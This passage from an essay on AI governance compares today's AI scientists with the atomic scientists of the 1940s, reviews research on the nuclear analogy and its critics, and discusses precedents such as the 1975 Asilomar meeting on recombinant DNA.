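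Acting before a disaster may also have an advantage. The military analyst Paul Scharre observes in a 2018 book, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that governments sometimes give up a weapon more readily while its value is uncertain, as they did with lasers designed to blind people. He also warns that they may not understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it used. The first point comes too late for AI in general, because its value is already plain, but it could still apply to things that nobody has built, such as superintelligence.

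The bomb's strategic value has a limit that AI's may not have, and this affects what might happen after the early campaign fails. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. The superpowers eventually reached that point, and some researchers think this made their later agreements possible. Nobody has identified such a point for AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that the first country with superintelligence could disable its enemies' command systems and overwhelm every defence. However, the limit on the bomb's value did little to calm the early nuclear race, and by 1959 the two arsenals held more than 10,000 weapons between them. The limit also cannot explain much about the campaign of 1946, because neither government was close to it then.

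The two groups gave their warnings at different stages. After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists could say that they had built the weapon they were warning about, but by then the government already had it. AI scientists are warning about systems that do not yet exist, so they may turn out to be wrong, but they can still change how those systems work or refuse to build them. Their position is closer to Bohr's in 1944, before the bomb was built. That position was risky for Bohr. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Churchill's view that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

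At least one difference is in the AI scientists' favour. In 1945 the great powers knew little about one another, and each side regarded the other's economic system as incompatible with its own. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers had more in common and knew far more about one another. American controls on chip exports have since damaged relations with China, but Chinese and Western AI scientists still sign joint statements.

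### The physicists in 1943

A thought experiment can show which tactics depended on the circumstances of 1945. Suppose it is 1943, and several companies sell small atomic bombs, much as others sell dynamite. Farmers use them to clear tree stumps, and builders use them to dig foundations. (Real atomic bombs could not be this small, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.) Each year's model is stronger than the last. Some of the companies' own physicists calculate that in a few years one of these bombs will destroy a city. Others think the calculation is wrong, and the two groups argue in the newspapers.

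a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from an investment firm, tells a similar story about a bomb-maker called McBombalds and asks what the reader would do about it. The physicists' problem is how to persuade customers who have used the product for years without an accident.

If the atomic scientists had been in the position of today's AI scientists, they would have lacked their best evidence, because no city would have been destroyed. A lecture on what an atomic bomb would do to Chicago would have sounded like a guess about a future product, and a colleague from a rival company could have disputed it.

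The scientists' argument that there is no secret would be very easy to make, because any foreign engineer could buy a bomb and take it apart. But the companies would use the same fact to argue that if American firms held back, German firms would sell the stronger bombs. In reality, a public campaign in 1943 would also have revealed to the German government that the Americans thought a bomb was practicable, a year after that government had decided not to pursue one.

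The physicists could still do some of their lobbying. They could testify, brief congressmen and complain about short hearings, but they would need different allies. The Farm Bureau helped them against the May-Johnson bill in 1945, but in this scenario its members use the product to clear their fields. The physicists might do better with the families of people the bombs had injured, but those families would probably want safer fuses, which a company could supply while it went on developing a model that could destroy a city. Radium tonics, which Americans really did buy, are a small precedent. The industrialist Eben Byers died in 1932 after drinking one for years. His death turned people against the tonics, but nobody took it as a reason to restrict nuclear physics.

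Public ownership of every uranium mine would be much harder to win support for, since it would mean buying out profitable companies and taking a useful tool from their customers. A licence for the largest bombs would have a better chance. But the international negotiations might go more smoothly. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies in 1943, and in this story neither has a weapon that can destroy a city. Neither would have to disarm first, so the diplomats would avoid the quarrel over stages that did so much damage in 1946. Bohr wanted an early approach to Moscow for this reason.

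Physicists campaigning in 1943 could also have stopped work, a tactic that the real movement lacked. A strike by a few hundred specialists could have seriously delayed the bomb then, although hardly any of them would have wanted to strike in wartime. By the autumn of 1945, a strike could not have removed the bomb from the arsenal. Employees of AI companies have some of this power now, and they will gradually lose it if AI systems take over more of the research.

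The physicists in this story have AI scientists' troubles because the story contains the features of AI that make campaigning hard, so it can't confirm that the comparison holds. It does show that without the bombing of Hiroshima, the atomic scientists would still have had their expertise in lobbying, but not their most famous plan or article.

### How researchers use the comparison

Researchers still compare AI with nuclear technology despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for publications in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she chose. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works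 that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

These rules suit a review of lessons, but they also excluded many short articles that dismiss the comparison, because writers who think nuclear history is irrelevant seldom study it closely. The 43 works are therefore not a fair sample of what experts think of the analogy.

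Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- how a transformative technology emerges, and how people first try to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

The last group of papers is the newest and most hopeful, and has little to do with bombs. These papers cover how regulators keep nuclear power stations safe, how the law makes operators liable for accidents, and how engineers report near misses. One proposal would require an AI developer to show that certain risks were below a fixed level before going ahead, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators. The single-case problem is much less serious here, since regulators in many countries have supervised hundreds of reactors for decades.

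Her main finding is that writers use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI to be much like the bomb. One is to borrow concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, to describe a rivalry exactly, including how it differs from the Cold War. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is an example. But people can borrow a concept without noticing its assumptions, as when they use deterrence and take for granted that each side can track the other.

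Writers also draw cautions from the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for that research. Boudreaux and colleagues inferred from the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Ord's caution is safer because the spying demonstrably happened, whereas theirs depends on one of several explanations for the plan's failure.

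The third use of the analogy is to widen the range of options that people will discuss. An international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work sounds less outlandish when people know that the American government proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. That precedent is not evidence that a monopoly would work, and the same history also makes preventive war easier to consider. Zaidi and Dafoe record that several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured using or threatening force against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

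Hatz also noticed that the earlier studies mostly compared AI with the nuclear history of the 1940s, while more recent ones look to the IAEA and the arms control treaties. She suggests that as AI advances, the most relevant period may change faster than researchers can publish.

### The case against making the comparison at all

Some critics think even a careful comparison does harm. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it raises false hopes of stopping the spread of AI models, and that any time spent on a nuclear-style agency is taken from work on standards for particular industries. A Peking University paper, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), calls the nuclear analogy a trap in its title. The analogy turned into a policy proposal very quickly. The paper traces UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for an AI agency to Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, who wanted to draw on nuclear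 controls to stop an AI arms race. OpenAI's essay of May 2023 is a likelier source, since Guterres first backed the idea a few weeks later.

The critics gained a better example in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Department of Defense clashed over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic had often compared AI to nuclear weapons, and the journalist Derek Thompson asked why, in that case, private companies should build it at all. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), went further. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who disputes this argument, calls it the most influential version of the charge that Anthropic was foolish to resist.

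The people who first compared AI with the bomb mostly wanted restraint. Ben Thompson accepted their comparison but took it as a reason for the government to take control. Campaigners cannot prevent such conclusions by explaining what they meant, but they could make them less likely by naming the part of nuclear history they have in mind. Someone told only that AI is like the bomb may think of arsenals when the speaker meant inspections.

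In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the comparison in this narrower form. They accept the usual differences but think they matter less for governance than critics suppose. They want to copy the IAEA's model of a staff that is protected from political pressure and has the technical skill to check governments' claims. They point out that in 2003 the agency's director contradicted the United States before the Security Council over Iraq's alleged weapons. Their argument answers Horowitz and Kahn better than it answers Ben Thompson, who was not interested in agencies.

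Hatz replies that policymakers already use the analogy, so scholars should examine it. That is sensible, but it is no reason to rely on this analogy alone. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that people in Washington habitually invoke the Manhattan Project, which hides the fact that the government is not the main builder of AI. The report on the meeting warns against assuming that one historical analogy can identify the right institution.

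### Asilomar and other precedents

Biologists set a precedent that ended better. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its risk. For some experiments this meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research in the field, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

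A campaigner who took Asilomar as the model would instead advise AI scientists to act before an industry grows up, stop their own work first, and ask for technical precautions rather than a new world authority. The pause letter of 2023 and the containment letter of October 2026 are both closer to this than to anything the atomic scientists did. But Asilomar worked in unusually favourable conditions. The biologists were among the people most at risk from an accident, few of them had a product to sell, and one agency could withhold grants from American laboratories that ignored the rules. The meeting did nothing to restrain the Soviet government, which was secretly building up a biological weapons programme that used the new methods.

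Other precedents support conflicting approaches. Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI rather than try to stop them from having it. They cite the agreement under which American and Soviet warships kept a safe distance from one another, and suggest that countries might likewise give notice of large training runs. But Scharre finds from military history that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. In the Second World War the European powers refrained from using poison gas against one another on the battlefield, while Britain and Germany failed to keep to limits on bombing civilians. "No gas" was a line everyone could recognise, and each side feared retaliation in kind. AI has few lines as clear, and most of the ones that campaigners have proposed, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, concern events inside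 a company's computers that a rival government could not see.
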